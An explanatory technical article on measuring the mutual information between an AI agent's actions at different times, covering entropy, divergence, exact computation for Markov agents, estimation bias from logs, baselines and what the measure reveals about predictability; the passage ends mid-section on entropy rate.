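# Mutual information between an agent's actions and the predictability of its behaviour

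## Agents, observers and the measures of information

The mutual information between an agent's actions measures, in bits, how much knowing what the agent did at one time reduces uncertainty about what it does at another. An observer is a person or program that watches an AI agent, such as one that answers customers' messages or plays a video game, and tries to forecast or explain what it does. How much the agent's past actions help with a forecast depends on the agent, the environment in which it acts, and the observer. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents improving by trial and error, has a standard way to describe the agent and its environment, and information theory provides ways to measure how much the past actions help.

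### The agent and its policy

An agent acts, its environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, write this exchange as a growing history, A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂ and so on, where A is an action and O an observation. In their simplest example, an agent faces several coins, any of which may be biased. Its action is to pick a coin and toss it, the observation is heads or tails, and earlier tosses do not change the odds of the present one. In a harder example, a dialogue system, an action is a whole message, and the reply to a question about wattage depends on what the two parties have already said about light bulbs.

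A state is everything about the situation that the agent's next action and the next situation depend on. In the dialogue, that includes the conversation so far. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Lu and colleagues begin with policies that depend on the full history, but no practical agent can store and reprocess an ever-growing record, so it keeps a bounded summary and updates it after each observation. This summary is the agent's memory, and it is part of the state because the next action depends on it.

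The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier states and actions do not help predict the next state. The state can include any part of the past that still matters, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Often the agent sees only part of the state, as a robot does when a door blocks its camera, and must then rely on its memory of earlier observations.

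An agent with a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A toy agent, the signal follower, watches a two-coloured signal and takes a different action for each colour. If it never errs, its policy is deterministic. If it sometimes takes the wrong action, its policy gives both actions some probability under each colour. Even without errors, its actions vary with the signal, so an observer who cannot see the signal may find them hard to forecast.

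### Uncertainty in bits

To an observer the agent is a sequence of actions, and Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, had worked out how to measure the uncertainty in such sequences long before anyone built agents of this kind. He pictured a source that emits symbols one at a time, each with a probability that may depend on the symbols before it. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

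H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit, a choice among n equally likely options has log₂ n bits, and a certain outcome has none. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and keep the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. He thought the real justification for the definitions was their implications rather than this proof.

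A weather forecast makes a convenient example. Skoglund (2025), in *Information Theory Assignment 1*, a problem sheet from the Swedish university KTH, gives the record of a weatherman as relative frequencies:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| Forecast: no rain | 1/16 | 10/16 |

Let X be the forecast and Y the weather. It rains on 3 days in 16, so

H(Y) = −(3/16) log₂ (3/16) − (13/16) log₂ (13/16) ≈ 0.696 bits.

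That is less than a coin toss, because dry days are so common. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable for someone who knows another:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x).

Rain is forecast on 5 days in 16. After a forecast of rain, it rains two times in five, and the entropy of the weather is 0.971 bits. After a forecast of no rain, it rains one time in eleven, and the entropy is 0.440 bits. Weighting the two entropies by how often each forecast comes gives H(Y|X) ≈ 0.606 bits. A forecast of rain leaves the listener *less* certain than no forecast at all (0.971 bits against 0.696). Uncertainty falls only on average over both forecasts, and Shannon showed that extra knowledge can never raise this average.

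Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≈ 0.6962 − 0.6056 = 0.0906 bits.

The calculation gives the same result in the other direction. The forecasts have an entropy of 0.896 bits, of which 0.805 remain for someone who knows the weather, so the mutual information is again 0.091 bits. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) derive this symmetry from the chain rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), by which the uncertainty about a pair equals the uncertainty about the first member plus what remains about the second once the first is known. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

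In the problem sheet, the weatherman's forecasts have only 0.09 bits of mutual information with the weather, though they are right on 12 days in 16. A student notices that always forecasting "no rain" would be right on 13 days, and applies for the job. The weatherman's boss, who has studied information theory, turns him down. The formula above supports this decision, because a forecast that never changes has zero mutual information with the weather.

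The weatherman's forecasts never change the best bet on rain or no rain, because even after a forecast of rain, the odds are three to two that it stays dry. They do change the probability of rain, from 19% to 40% after a forecast of rain and to 9% after a forecast of no rain, which may well matter to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Skoglund also describes an imaginary gadget that predicts a fair coin with 80% accuracy. If its errors fall evenly on heads and tails, it supplies 0.278 bits per toss, although it is right slightly less often than the student would have been. The share of correct guesses is therefore a poor substitute for mutual information, and the two can rank forecasters in opposite orders.

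Bits are the right score for a guessing game described in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017), in which the forecaster states a probability for every outcome instead of naming just one, as the bettor above did. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Apart from scale and an added constant, this is the only penalty that encourages honest forecasts and depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Entropy is the lowest average penalty that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can achieve, and mutual information is the amount by which a piece of side information lowers it. For example, the average penalty for guessing the suit of a playing card is two bits. Knowing the card's colour lowers it to one, so the colour provides one bit of information about the suit. The card's face value provides none,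 since every suit has the same thirteen values.

### Evidence for one distribution over another

Observers of agents seldom know the true probabilities. They have a guess at the policy, or several rival guesses, and need to know how fast the agent's behaviour will tell these apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. For a true distribution p and a rival q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

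The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average evidence per observation for p over q when p is true. Each observation x multiplies the odds of p against q by p(x)/q(x), the logarithm converts that factor to bits, and the sum averages the bits, weighting each observation by its probability under p. The statisticians Kullback and Leibler introduced the measure for this purpose, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" among its names.

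Chodrow illustrates the divergence with a very large deck of cards from which someone has secretly removed all the black ones. A player who believes the deck is full keeps drawing red cards. Each red card is twice as likely to come from the doctored deck as from a full one, so each draw supplies one bit of evidence against the player's belief. Chodrow estimates that the chance of a full deck producing something like the observed mix of suits over 100 draws is around 10⁻³⁰. The divergence is not symmetric. If the deck is full and the player believes it is all red, the divergence is infinite, because the first black card refutes the belief outright.

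Two candidate policies for an agent can be hard to tell apart because they act alike in the states the observer has watched. The divergence per action is then close to zero, so even a long record does little to distinguish them.

The same quantity, D(p‖q), measures the loss added by forecasting with the wrong probabilities. A forecaster who uses q while the truth is p has an average log loss equal to the entropy of p plus D(p‖q). The *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) states this sum in its general, conditional form. For example, someone who knows nothing about the local climate and gives rain a 50% chance has a loss of one bit a day. Of that, 0.696 bits come from the weather itself, and the remaining 0.304 come from their ignorance, which a look at past records would remove.

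Mutual information is an average of such divergences. Each one compares the probability of rain after hearing a forecast with the probability before. The divergence is 0.175 bits for a forecast of rain and 0.052 bits for a forecast of no rain, and their weighted average is the 0.091 bits found above.

### Why an edited record cannot hold more

Many observers see only a log of the agent's behaviour, or a summary of that log. The data processing inequality limits how informative such a record can be, because processing a variable cannot add information about another variable. This holds for both noisy and exact processing, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* and the *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* both state.

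Suppose a newspaper prints the weatherman's forecast but, through typesetting errors, reverses it at random one day in ten. Its readers get 0.056 bits of information about the weather, while the weatherman's own listeners get 0.091. Without another source, readers cannot recover the difference, however they interpret the printed forecast.

The proof is short. Write W for the weather, F for the forecast and N for the newspaper's version. The information that F and N together carry about W splits in two ways, depending on which of them one learns first:

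I(W;F) + I(W;N|F) = I(W;N) + I(W;F|N).

The terms with a bar are conditional mutual information, so I(W;N|F) is what N adds about W for someone who already knows F. A reader who knows the forecast learns nothing more about the weather from the misprint, so this term is zero. Since I(W;F|N) cannot be negative, I(W;N) is at most I(W;F). Chodrow gives this form of the argument for exact processing, but it holds whenever N depends on the weather only through F.

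### Predictable to whom

Each of these quantities depends on the observer as well as the agent. Anyone who calls an agent predictable therefore has to specify what the observer sees, what it knows about the agent's policy, and how much it can compute.

How predictable an agent is can depend on what the observer sees. One of the agents that Lu and colleagues describe plays arcade games using a set of neural networks, each with its own estimate of every action's value. At fixed intervals the agent picks one network at random, and until the next pick it takes whichever action has the highest estimate from that network. An observer who can read the agent's memory knows which network is in use and can work out each action from the screen, unless several actions tie for the highest estimate. If the observer can watch only the joystick, the player's style seems to change at intervals for no visible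 reason.

How predictable an agent appears also depends on how far back the observer can look. Shannon proved that uncertainty about the next symbol never increases when the observer considers more of the preceding symbols, and that it approaches a limit, the entropy rate. He estimated that in ordinary English, structure within about eight letters is enough to determine roughly half of what a person writes. A related measure, predictive information, is the mutual information between a sequence's whole past and its whole future.

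Knowing an agent's policy is different from seeing the situation it faces. Lu and colleagues, writing about the design of agents, distinguish the randomness an agent generates in its own computations, the randomness of the environment, and ignorance of how the environment works. An outside observer faces all three and usually does not know the policy either. More data can remove the ignorance, but the agent's own random draws remain unpredictable until they happen. An observer may also know the policy well and still be unsure of the agent's goal, so legibility, meaning how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the agent's actions, needs separate treatment.

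The formulas above assume unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans by the standard definition but are useless to an interceptor who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting them creates information that the interceptor can use, so the data processing inequality no longer holds for an observer with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related point that an observer with limited computing time cannot forecast the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but may still learn how often the system visits each region of its possible states.

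## How to compute the mutual information between actions at two times

Computing the mutual information between an agent's action at time t and its action k steps later requires a table of the probability of every possible pair of actions. With the agent's policy and a model of its environment, you can calculate these probabilities, and therefore the mutual information, exactly. If you have only a log of the agent's actions, you must estimate the mutual information, and the simplest estimate comes out too high.

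### The joint table

Call the earlier action a, the later one a′, and the number of steps between them, the lag, k. The table is

p(a,a′) = Σ d(s) π(a|s) [Pₐ Mᵏ⁻¹](s,s′) π(a′|s′),

where the sum runs over every state s at time t and every state s′ at time t + k. The factor d(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t, and π(a|s) is the probability that its policy then picks a. Pₐ is a matrix, here a square table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action a. M is the matrix for a step on which the action could be anything. It averages the matrices Pₐ, weighting each by the probability that the policy picks that action in that state. Multiplying by M for each of the remaining k − 1 steps carries the state forward to time t + k, where π(a′|s′) gives the probability of the second action.

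M exists because a fixed policy in a fixed environment makes the whole system an ordinary Markov process, as *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) sets out for deterministic policies. In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2010) build a one-step table in much the same way for a robot's successive sensor readings. They multiply the distribution of readings, the policy and a learned model of the world, then sum over the actions, whereas the formula above keeps the actions and sums over the states.

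The first step needs Pₐ rather than M because the first action can affect where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent in a hallway tosses a fair coin to choose between a left and a right door. Each door leads to a room with a lever, which the agent always pushes left in the left room and right in the right room. The second action always matches the first, so the two actions have one bit of mutual information. Using M for the first step would make both rooms equally likely whichever door the agent chose, so the computed mutual information would be zero.

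Once the table is complete, its row sums give p(a) and its column sums give p(a′). The mutual information is

I = Σ p(a,a′) log₂ [p(a,a′) / (p(a) p(a′))].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real table from the one that independent actions would produce.

The choice of d depends on the question. If the agent always starts in the same state, applying M to that state t times gives d, so the mutual information depends on t. For an agent that has been running for a long time, d is normally the stationary distribution, which M leaves unchanged.

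With n states, m actions and a lag of k steps, the calculation takes about m·k·n² multiplications, because each possible first action requires multiplying a list of n probabilities by k matrices. Ten actions, ten steps and 10,000 states take ten billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a minute. The work grows in proportion to the lag, but with the square of the number of states. Comparing all policies takes far more computation, because there are mⁿ deterministic ones alone.

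### The signal follower

The signal follower's signal changes colour with probability q = 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does, and the agent slips (takes the wrong action) with probability ε. In the long run each colour shows half the time, so each action occurs half the time and has one bit of entropy. By symmetry the whole table depends on one number, the probability δ that the two actions differ:

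I = 1 − h(δ), with h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1−δ) log₂ (1−δ).

The function h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

The two actions differ when an odd number of reversals separates them. A reversal is a slip at either end or a change of colour on any of the k steps. For independent reversals, one minus twice the probability of an odd number is the product of the same expression for each reversal, so

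1 − 2δ = (1−2ε)² (1−2q)ᵏ.

At lag 1 with ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512, so δ = 0.244. The joint table has 0.378 in each of the two cells where the actions match and 0.122 in each of the others, and the mutual information is 0.198 bits. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Lag | No slips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.198 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.125 | 0.019 |
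| 5 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

An agent that takes the right action nine times in ten loses more than 60% of the information at lag 1, because it can slip at either of the two times. Since ε equals q in this example, the possible slips reduce the information as much as two more steps of the signal would, so the agent's value at lag 1 is 0.198 bits, the same as a slip-free agent's at lag 3. Distinguishing an unreliable agent from a changeable signal therefore requires values at several lags, because slips lower the whole curve while the signal determines how fast it falls.

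### Why the information fades

If the signal is red now, the chance that it is red after one, two and three steps is 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756. The amount by which this chance exceeds one half is multiplied by 0.8 each step. When 1 − 2δ is small, the mutual information is close to (1−2δ)²/(2 ln 2) bits, so it is multiplied by 0.8² = 0.64 each step and halves about every step and a half.

Lin and Tegmark (2016) prove the general version in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*. If a Markov process can get from every state to every other and has no fixed cycle, the mutual information between two times k steps apart eventually falls in proportion to λ²ᵏ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix. For the signal, λ is 0.8. The result also holds for noisy outputs of the process, such as the actions of an agent that slips.

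Their proof for noisy outputs assumes that the outputs do not affect the hidden process, which is true of the signal follower but not of the agent in the hallway. Treating the state and action together as one larger state solves this problem, because these pairs form a Markov process and the action is one part of each pair.

Lin and Tegmark use rational mutual information, the average of p(a,a′)/[p(a)p(a′)] minus one, because it is easier to calculate. It is an upper bound on the mutual information measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits). When the variables are nearly independent, the mutual information is half the rational version. For the signal follower in this limit, the mutual information is (1−2δ)²/2 and the rational version is (1−2δ)². Lin and Tegmark describe the two as equal in this limit, which appears to be a slip, but it doesn't affect the theorem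 because both decay at the same rate.

When the conditions fail, the information may not fade at all. If a patrol robot strictly alternates between two doors and the observer does not know where in the cycle it began, its actions have one bit of mutual information at every lag. Information can also persist when an agent settles permanently into one of two routines on its first day. Lin and Tegmark show that if a single action identifies the routine, the mutual information is the sum of a part that fades and the entropy of the choice of routine, which does not fade.

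### Agents with memory

The formula covers agents with memory if each state includes both the situation and the contents of the agent's memory. The transition matrices must then describe how both change.

Suppose a signal follower never slips but, at random half the time, repeats its last action without checking the signal. Its state is the present colour and its last action, so it has four states instead of two. At lag 1, δ = 1/12 and the mutual information is 0.586 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for the agent that always follows the signal. The repeating agent shows the wrong action one time in twelve. If its errors were independent slips at the same rate, the mutual information would be 0.236 bits. The error rate alone therefore does not determine the mutual information, because errors that persist from one step to the next can raise it.

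The exact calculation is harder for agents with larger memories because they have more states. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, note that a policy can have memory by taking several past sensor readings as its input. Each added reading multiplies the number of states. Lin and Tegmark give the example of a process with only four symbols that depends on the last thousand symbols, whose matrix would have more than 10⁶⁰² entries. For an agent like that, the exact calculation is possible only with a much shorter summary of the past that works equally well.

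Measured information can also give a lower bound on the size of an agent's unseen memory. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) prove in *Memory Lens* that the information an agent's history gives about its present action, beyond what the present observation gives, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states its memory can take. If the history adds two bits, the memory has at least four states, though the agent may store far more than its actions reveal.

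### Whole histories are harder

An observer could use many more actions than a single pair. If the signal follower never slips, its latest action reveals the colour and older actions add nothing. If it sometimes slips, each action is only a noisy sign of the colour, and older actions help show whether the latest was a slip. For ε = 0.1, the latest action gives 0.198 bits about the next one, the latest two give 0.225, and the latest three give 0.232.

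A sequence like this, made up of noisy outputs from an unobserved Markov process, is called a hidden Markov process. The outputs are generally not Markov, and *The entropy rate of the binary symmetric channel in the rare transitions* notes that no closed formula exists for their entropy rate (the uncertainty about the next output given the entire past), a problem that the statistician David Blackwell posed. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, trace the difficulty to the number of cases a forecaster must distinguish. For the signal follower, the best forecast depends on the probability that the signal is red, given every action so far. Different histories lead to different probabilities, and there are normally infinitely many possible values.

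Zuk, Kanter and Domany analyse the signal follower's process in *The Entropy of a Binary Hidden Markov Process*, as a model of a message sent through a noisy channel. They expand the entropy in powers of the slip rate. For q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first three terms are 0.325, 0.035 and −0.004 nats, which shrink quickly. At ε = 0.1 they are 0.325, 0.352 and −0.430, so the expansion doesn't help. They also describe conditioning on longer and longer stretches of the past, as in the figures of 0.198, 0.225 and 0.232 bits. Each figure is a lower bound on the information that the entire past provides, and for this agent the bounds rise very little after the third. Jurgens and Crutchfield also give an efficient numerical method, so the lack of a formula is mostly an inconvenience when the model is small.

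### Counting pairs in a log

An observer without access to the policy can count how often each pair of actions occurs in a log, divide each count by the total, and put the resulting table into the formula. This works with plenty of data, but with little data it overstates the mutual information, often badly.

Suppose an agent has 20 types of action, chooses among them independently at every step, and leaves a log of 1,000 pairs. The true mutual information is zero. The table has 400 cells, so each should receive two or three pairs, but by chance some receive none and others six or more. The formula treats this unevenness as dependence. To first order, counting underestimates the entropy of a variable with K possible values by (K−1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of observations. The table of pairs has K² cells, so its entropy suffers much more than that of the single actions. Mutual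 information is the sum of the two single entropies minus the entropy of the pair, and the errors combine to

(K² − 1 − 2(K − 1)) / (2N ln 2) = (K−1)² / (2N ln 2).

For 20 types and 1,000 pairs, this is 361/1,386, or about 0.26 spurious bits. That is more than the true value for a signal follower that slips one time in ten.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from one continuous log rarely are. For 1,000 successive pairs from a slip-free signal follower, the formula gives 0.0007 bits of spurious information, while the actual amount at long lags is about 0.0033 bits. The signal keeps its colour for ten steps on average, so the log contains much less independent evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would. From lag 13 onwards, the spurious information exceeds the true mutual information.

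One correction is to subtract the formula's amount. Another replaces the logarithm of each count with a slightly smaller number. Lin and Tegmark use an estimator of this kind by the physicist Peter Grassberger,

H ≈ ln N − (1/N) Σ Nᵢ ψ(Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is how often value i occurs and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to ln n − 1/(2n) for large n. For a value that occurs ten times, the change is small (2.25 in place of 2.30). For a value that occurs once, it is large (−0.58 in place of 0), which is where counting does worst. Dann and colleagues use a later variant and report that plain counting and two other estimators gave very similar results on their data. They had 10,000 games for each agent, and an observer with a few hundred actions should not expect the same agreement.

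A longer log helps separate real information from spurious information. Spurious information falls in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the log in the example cuts it from 0.26 bits to 0.13, while real information does not change. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) applies this check to the parts of speech in text, and the estimates at each distance settle as the data grow. The check matters most at long lags, where little real information remains. Lin and Tegmark report that information between characters in text falls slowly, roughly as a power of the distance, which no Markov process of limited size could produce. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) questions whether their method measures this properly. In its own data, the information drops fast and nearly levels off after about ten characters, and the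 slow decline beyond that point is easy to mistake for a power law. The 2025 study does find a power law, but only for parts of speech, so it does not settle the dispute over characters.

### A shuffled baseline

The most useful safeguard against spurious mutual information is to shuffle the later actions among the pairs and measure again. Shuffling breaks the connection between the two actions, so any mutual information that remains is spurious. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large a value chance alone can produce.

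Dann and colleagues use a test of this kind. They trained a separate neural network to play each of 49 Atari games, with the last four screens as its input, and measured how much each screen contributed to the choice of action. For the baseline, they replaced every action with a random draw from the agent's overall mix of actions, and repeated this 100 times. They counted a result as significant only if it reached the 95th percentile of these runs. The networks' use of earlier screens differed sharply from game to game.

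Shuffling single actions also destroys any tendency of the agent to repeat itself, so the baseline comes out too low for a persistent agent. This matters little with 10,000 separate games, but it can be serious with one long log. Shifting one copy of the long log against the other by a long random distance gives a better baseline, because it preserves the repetition and breaks only the pairing.

### A trained predictor

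Instead of counting, the observer can train a program to forecast the later action from the earlier one, and then test it on a part of the log that it has not seen. Its average log loss there is the cross-entropy. On average this cannot be lower than the true conditional entropy, so

H(A′) − cross-entropy ≤ I(A;A′),

where A and A′ are the two actions. A better predictor gives a higher bound.

At lag 1, the signal follower with ε = 0.1 repeats its action 75.6% of the time. A predictor that assigns a repeat a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.925 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.075 bits, well below the true 0.198. If the predictor assigns 95%, the bound is −0.11 bits, which is correct but useless. A low bound can therefore mean that the actions have little mutual information or that the predictor is poor, and the observer cannot tell which from the bound alone.

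The observer also has to estimate the entropy H(A′) from the log. For single actions, the error is small. With 20 action types and 1,000 observations, counting underestimates H(A′) by only about 0.014 bits, and an underestimate only lowers the lower bound on the mutual information, so the bound still holds. For variables with very many possible values, such as whole messages, the observer needs a second trained model to estimate H(A′). *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) points out that the difference between the two models' cross-entropies is then neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the second model's cross-entropy overestimates H(A′).

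Random variation in the test data adds further error. McAllester and Stratos give a guarantee that depends on the predictor's largest possible loss. If the predictor assigns every action a probability of at least 1%, that loss is at most 6.64 bits. With 1,000 independent test pairs, the measured cross-entropy is then within about 0.29 bits of the true value with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.03 bits takes 100,000 pairs. The guarantee covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller, but an observer who claims to have found 0.1 bits of mutual information needs a lot of data or a baseline.

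### Limits on any estimator

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on any method that takes N pairs and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. For N of at least 50, this bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 27 bits for a thousand pairs and 47 bits for a million.

Certifying a large mutual information takes a sample that grows exponentially with it, because of a version of the birthday paradox. A sample of N draws from a few times N² equally likely outcomes will probably contain no repeats. It then looks like a sample from a vastly larger set of outcomes, where the entropy could be hundreds of bits. A method that must be right in both cases cannot certify more than the entropy of the smaller set, which is a little over 2 ln N nats. The same limit applies to mutual information,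 which can never exceed entropy. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that the required sample grows exponentially.

This limit rarely matters for single actions, but it does matter for long histories and for actions that are whole documents. With 20 action types, two single actions share at most 4.3 bits, which is well under the limit for a log of any reasonable size.

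Neural networks do not escape it. McAllester and Stratos tested several neural estimators on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. One was MINE, which trains a network to raise a lower bound on the mutual information. Another was contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to pick out the true partner of an item from a set of candidates. They compared these with the difference between two trained models' cross-entropies, giving each method 128 pairs at a time for 3,000 training steps. The values are in nats:

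| True value | MINE | Contrastive predictive coding | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The contrastive predictive coding estimate cannot exceed ln 128, or about 4.85 nats, because the method is based on picking one item from 128 candidates. MINE depends on an average of exponentials, which very rare events can dominate, and a sample will often miss those events. McAllester and Stratos found MINE unstable and also found an error in the published proof that it converges with a moderate amount of data.

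The comparison overstates every method's accuracy, because each was tuned to come as close as possible to the known answer. The difference of entropies had a further advantage in the column above because its models belonged to the same family as the data, though it did almost equally well with a family that did not match. On real text it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value should be close to zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits but much larger than any value in the signal follower's table. Counting with a baseline works better when there are only a few types of action.

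### Grouping actions into types

Real agents seldom have a predefined list of 20 actions, so the analyst has to decide which actions count as the same. By the data processing inequality, grouping actions can lower the true mutual information but never raise it.

Suppose a signal follower pushes a lever left or right according to the colour, and gently or hard according to a fair coin. When all four possible actions are kept distinct, the mutual information between actions at lag 1 without slips is 0.531 bits. Grouping the actions by direction keeps all 0.531 bits, but grouping them by force leaves none, so an observer who recorded only how hard the agent pushed would wrongly conclude that its actions were unrelated.

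Coarser groups also need less data. Merging 20 types into five cuts the spurious information in 1,000 pairs from about 0.26 bits to 0.01. The measured value may therefore fall after grouping even when no real information is lost, so a fair comparison requires correcting both values for spurious information. If the observer tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest value, that value tends to be high partly by chance, so it is best to choose the groups on one part of the log and measure on another.

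To count continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, one must choose how finely to divide them. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) sorts such actions into narrow bins and counts them over 50 episodes to measure the mutual information between states and actions. Its policies are deterministic, so the state determines the action and the mutual information equals the entropy of the binned actions, which depends directly on the bin width.

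Mutual information over time also depends on the resolution of the measurements. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (Martius and Olbrich, 2015) shows that for a deterministic system with continuous states, the mutual information between present and future grows without limit as the measurements become finer. If the motion has a single underlying dimension, as a steady walk roughly does, each halving of the bin width adds about one bit. Noise stops this growth once the bins are narrower than the noise. Two figures for continuous actions are therefore comparable only if they were computed at the same resolution.

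Montúfar and colleagues used the coarsest useful discretization, one bit, for each of the 24 continuous sensors on a simulated six-legged robot. With six on-off foot sensors added, there were still over a billion possible combined readings, too many for any log to cover. So they measured each sensor's mutual information with its own next reading and averaged the results, which needs far less data but misses any dependence between legs.

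### When the behaviour changes

All of these estimates assume that the agent follows the same policy throughout the log. If the agent is still learning, or if someone has updated it, the log mixes several policies. Dann and colleagues note that their results then hold for the mixture, which may not resemble any of the policies in it.

Pooling periods in which an agent behaves differently can create mutual information between its actions. Suppose an agent picks left 90% of the time in the first half of a log and 10% in the second half, with every choice independent of the others. The mutual information is zero within each half but 0.320 bits in the pooled log, and it stays near that value at all lags much shorter than the log. An observer who does not know which half an action comes from does gain this information, because one action is strong evidence about the half and therefore about the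 next action. However, the positive value does not mean that the agent remembers its earlier choices.

Mixing periods of different behaviour can also hide information. If a signal follower never slips in the first half of a log and slips a quarter of the time in the second, the mutual information at lag 1 is 0.531 bits in the first half and 0.029 bits in the second. The average is 0.280 bits, but the pooled log gives only 0.189. An observer who suspects a change should measure each period separately and shuffle only within periods when making a baseline.

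Sparse data is again a problem when measuring short periods. Montúfar and colleagues tracked their robot while it was learning by using only the latest 100 readings. With one-bit sensors, a window of that length produces around 0.01 bits of spurious information, or more if the readings are persistent. With 20 types of action, it would produce about two bits.

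## What mutual information between actions does and does not measure

The mutual information between two actions measures how much learning the earlier action improves an observer's forecast of the later one. Even an exact value does not show how predictable the agent is, because the value will also be low if the later action was already easy to forecast without knowing the earlier one.

### Five agents with two actions

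Suppose five agents choose between left and right at every step. The first always goes left. The second tosses a fair coin. The third alternates, but the observer does not know which side it started on. The fourth follows, without error, a signal that changes colour one step in ten. The fifth chooses at random, going left 99 times in 100. The observer knows each agent's rule, sees only its last action A, and must predict its next action A′. Entropies and mutual information are in bits, and the best error rate is how often the best possible guess is wrong.

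| Agent | H(A′) | I(A;A′) | H(A′\|A) | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Signal follower, no slips | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 10% |
| 99-to-1 coin | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 1% |

Three of the agents have zero mutual information between their actions, yet forecasts of their behaviour range from perfect to useless. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, explain that mutual information is zero either when the variables are independent, as with the coins, or when one of them has no entropy and so no information to share. An observer who finds zero mutual information therefore also needs to know H(A′) to judge how predictable the agent is.

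Positive values can be misleading too. The signal follower has 0.531 bits of mutual information and the 99-to-1 coin has none, yet forecasts of the signal follower fail ten times as often. Mutual information cannot exceed H(A′), so an agent that nearly always does the same thing must have a low value. Comparing predictability by mutual information is fair between agents with the same H(A′). The three agents that use both actions equally often have the same H(A′), and among them, more mutual information means a better forecast.

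This matters when someone trains an agent to raise such a measure. Martius and Olbrich point out that a robot's behaviour must be both varied and orderly for the value to be high. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, propose training an agent to maximise the information that its present state and action together give about the next state. One of their test worlds has two states, and the agent can try to stay or switch. Either choice always works in one state, while in the other the agent ends up in each state half the time whatever it tries. An agent that always stayed in the reliable state would be perfectly predictable, but the measure would be zero because nothing varied. The policy that maximises the measure chooses to stay in that state only three times in four.

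It also matters which variables the measure compares. In another of Still and Precup's examples, the agent can set its probability of switching states anywhere from 0 to 1. The best policy by their measure uses only 0 (certain to stay) and 1 (certain to switch), and picks between them with a fair coin toss. The present state and the action together therefore determine the next state. But the actions are independent of each other, so they have no mutual information with each other, and nobody can expect to predict more than half of them correctly.

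### Entropy rate and predictive information

An observer usually has more than one past action to go on. Write H(n) for the entropy of a run of n successive actions, and assume that the agent's statistics do not change over time. The nth action adds H(n) − H(n−1) to the total, which is the uncertainty about that action for someone who has seen the n − 1 before it. This amount never rises as n grows, and its limit is the entropy rate:

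r = lim H(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

No length of record brings the average uncertainty about the next action below r. Early in a run, however, each action adds more than r, because the observer has little past to use. The sum of these extra amounts is

E = Σ [H(n) − H(n−1) − r],

and when E is finite, the entropy of a long run is

H(n) ≈ E + rn.

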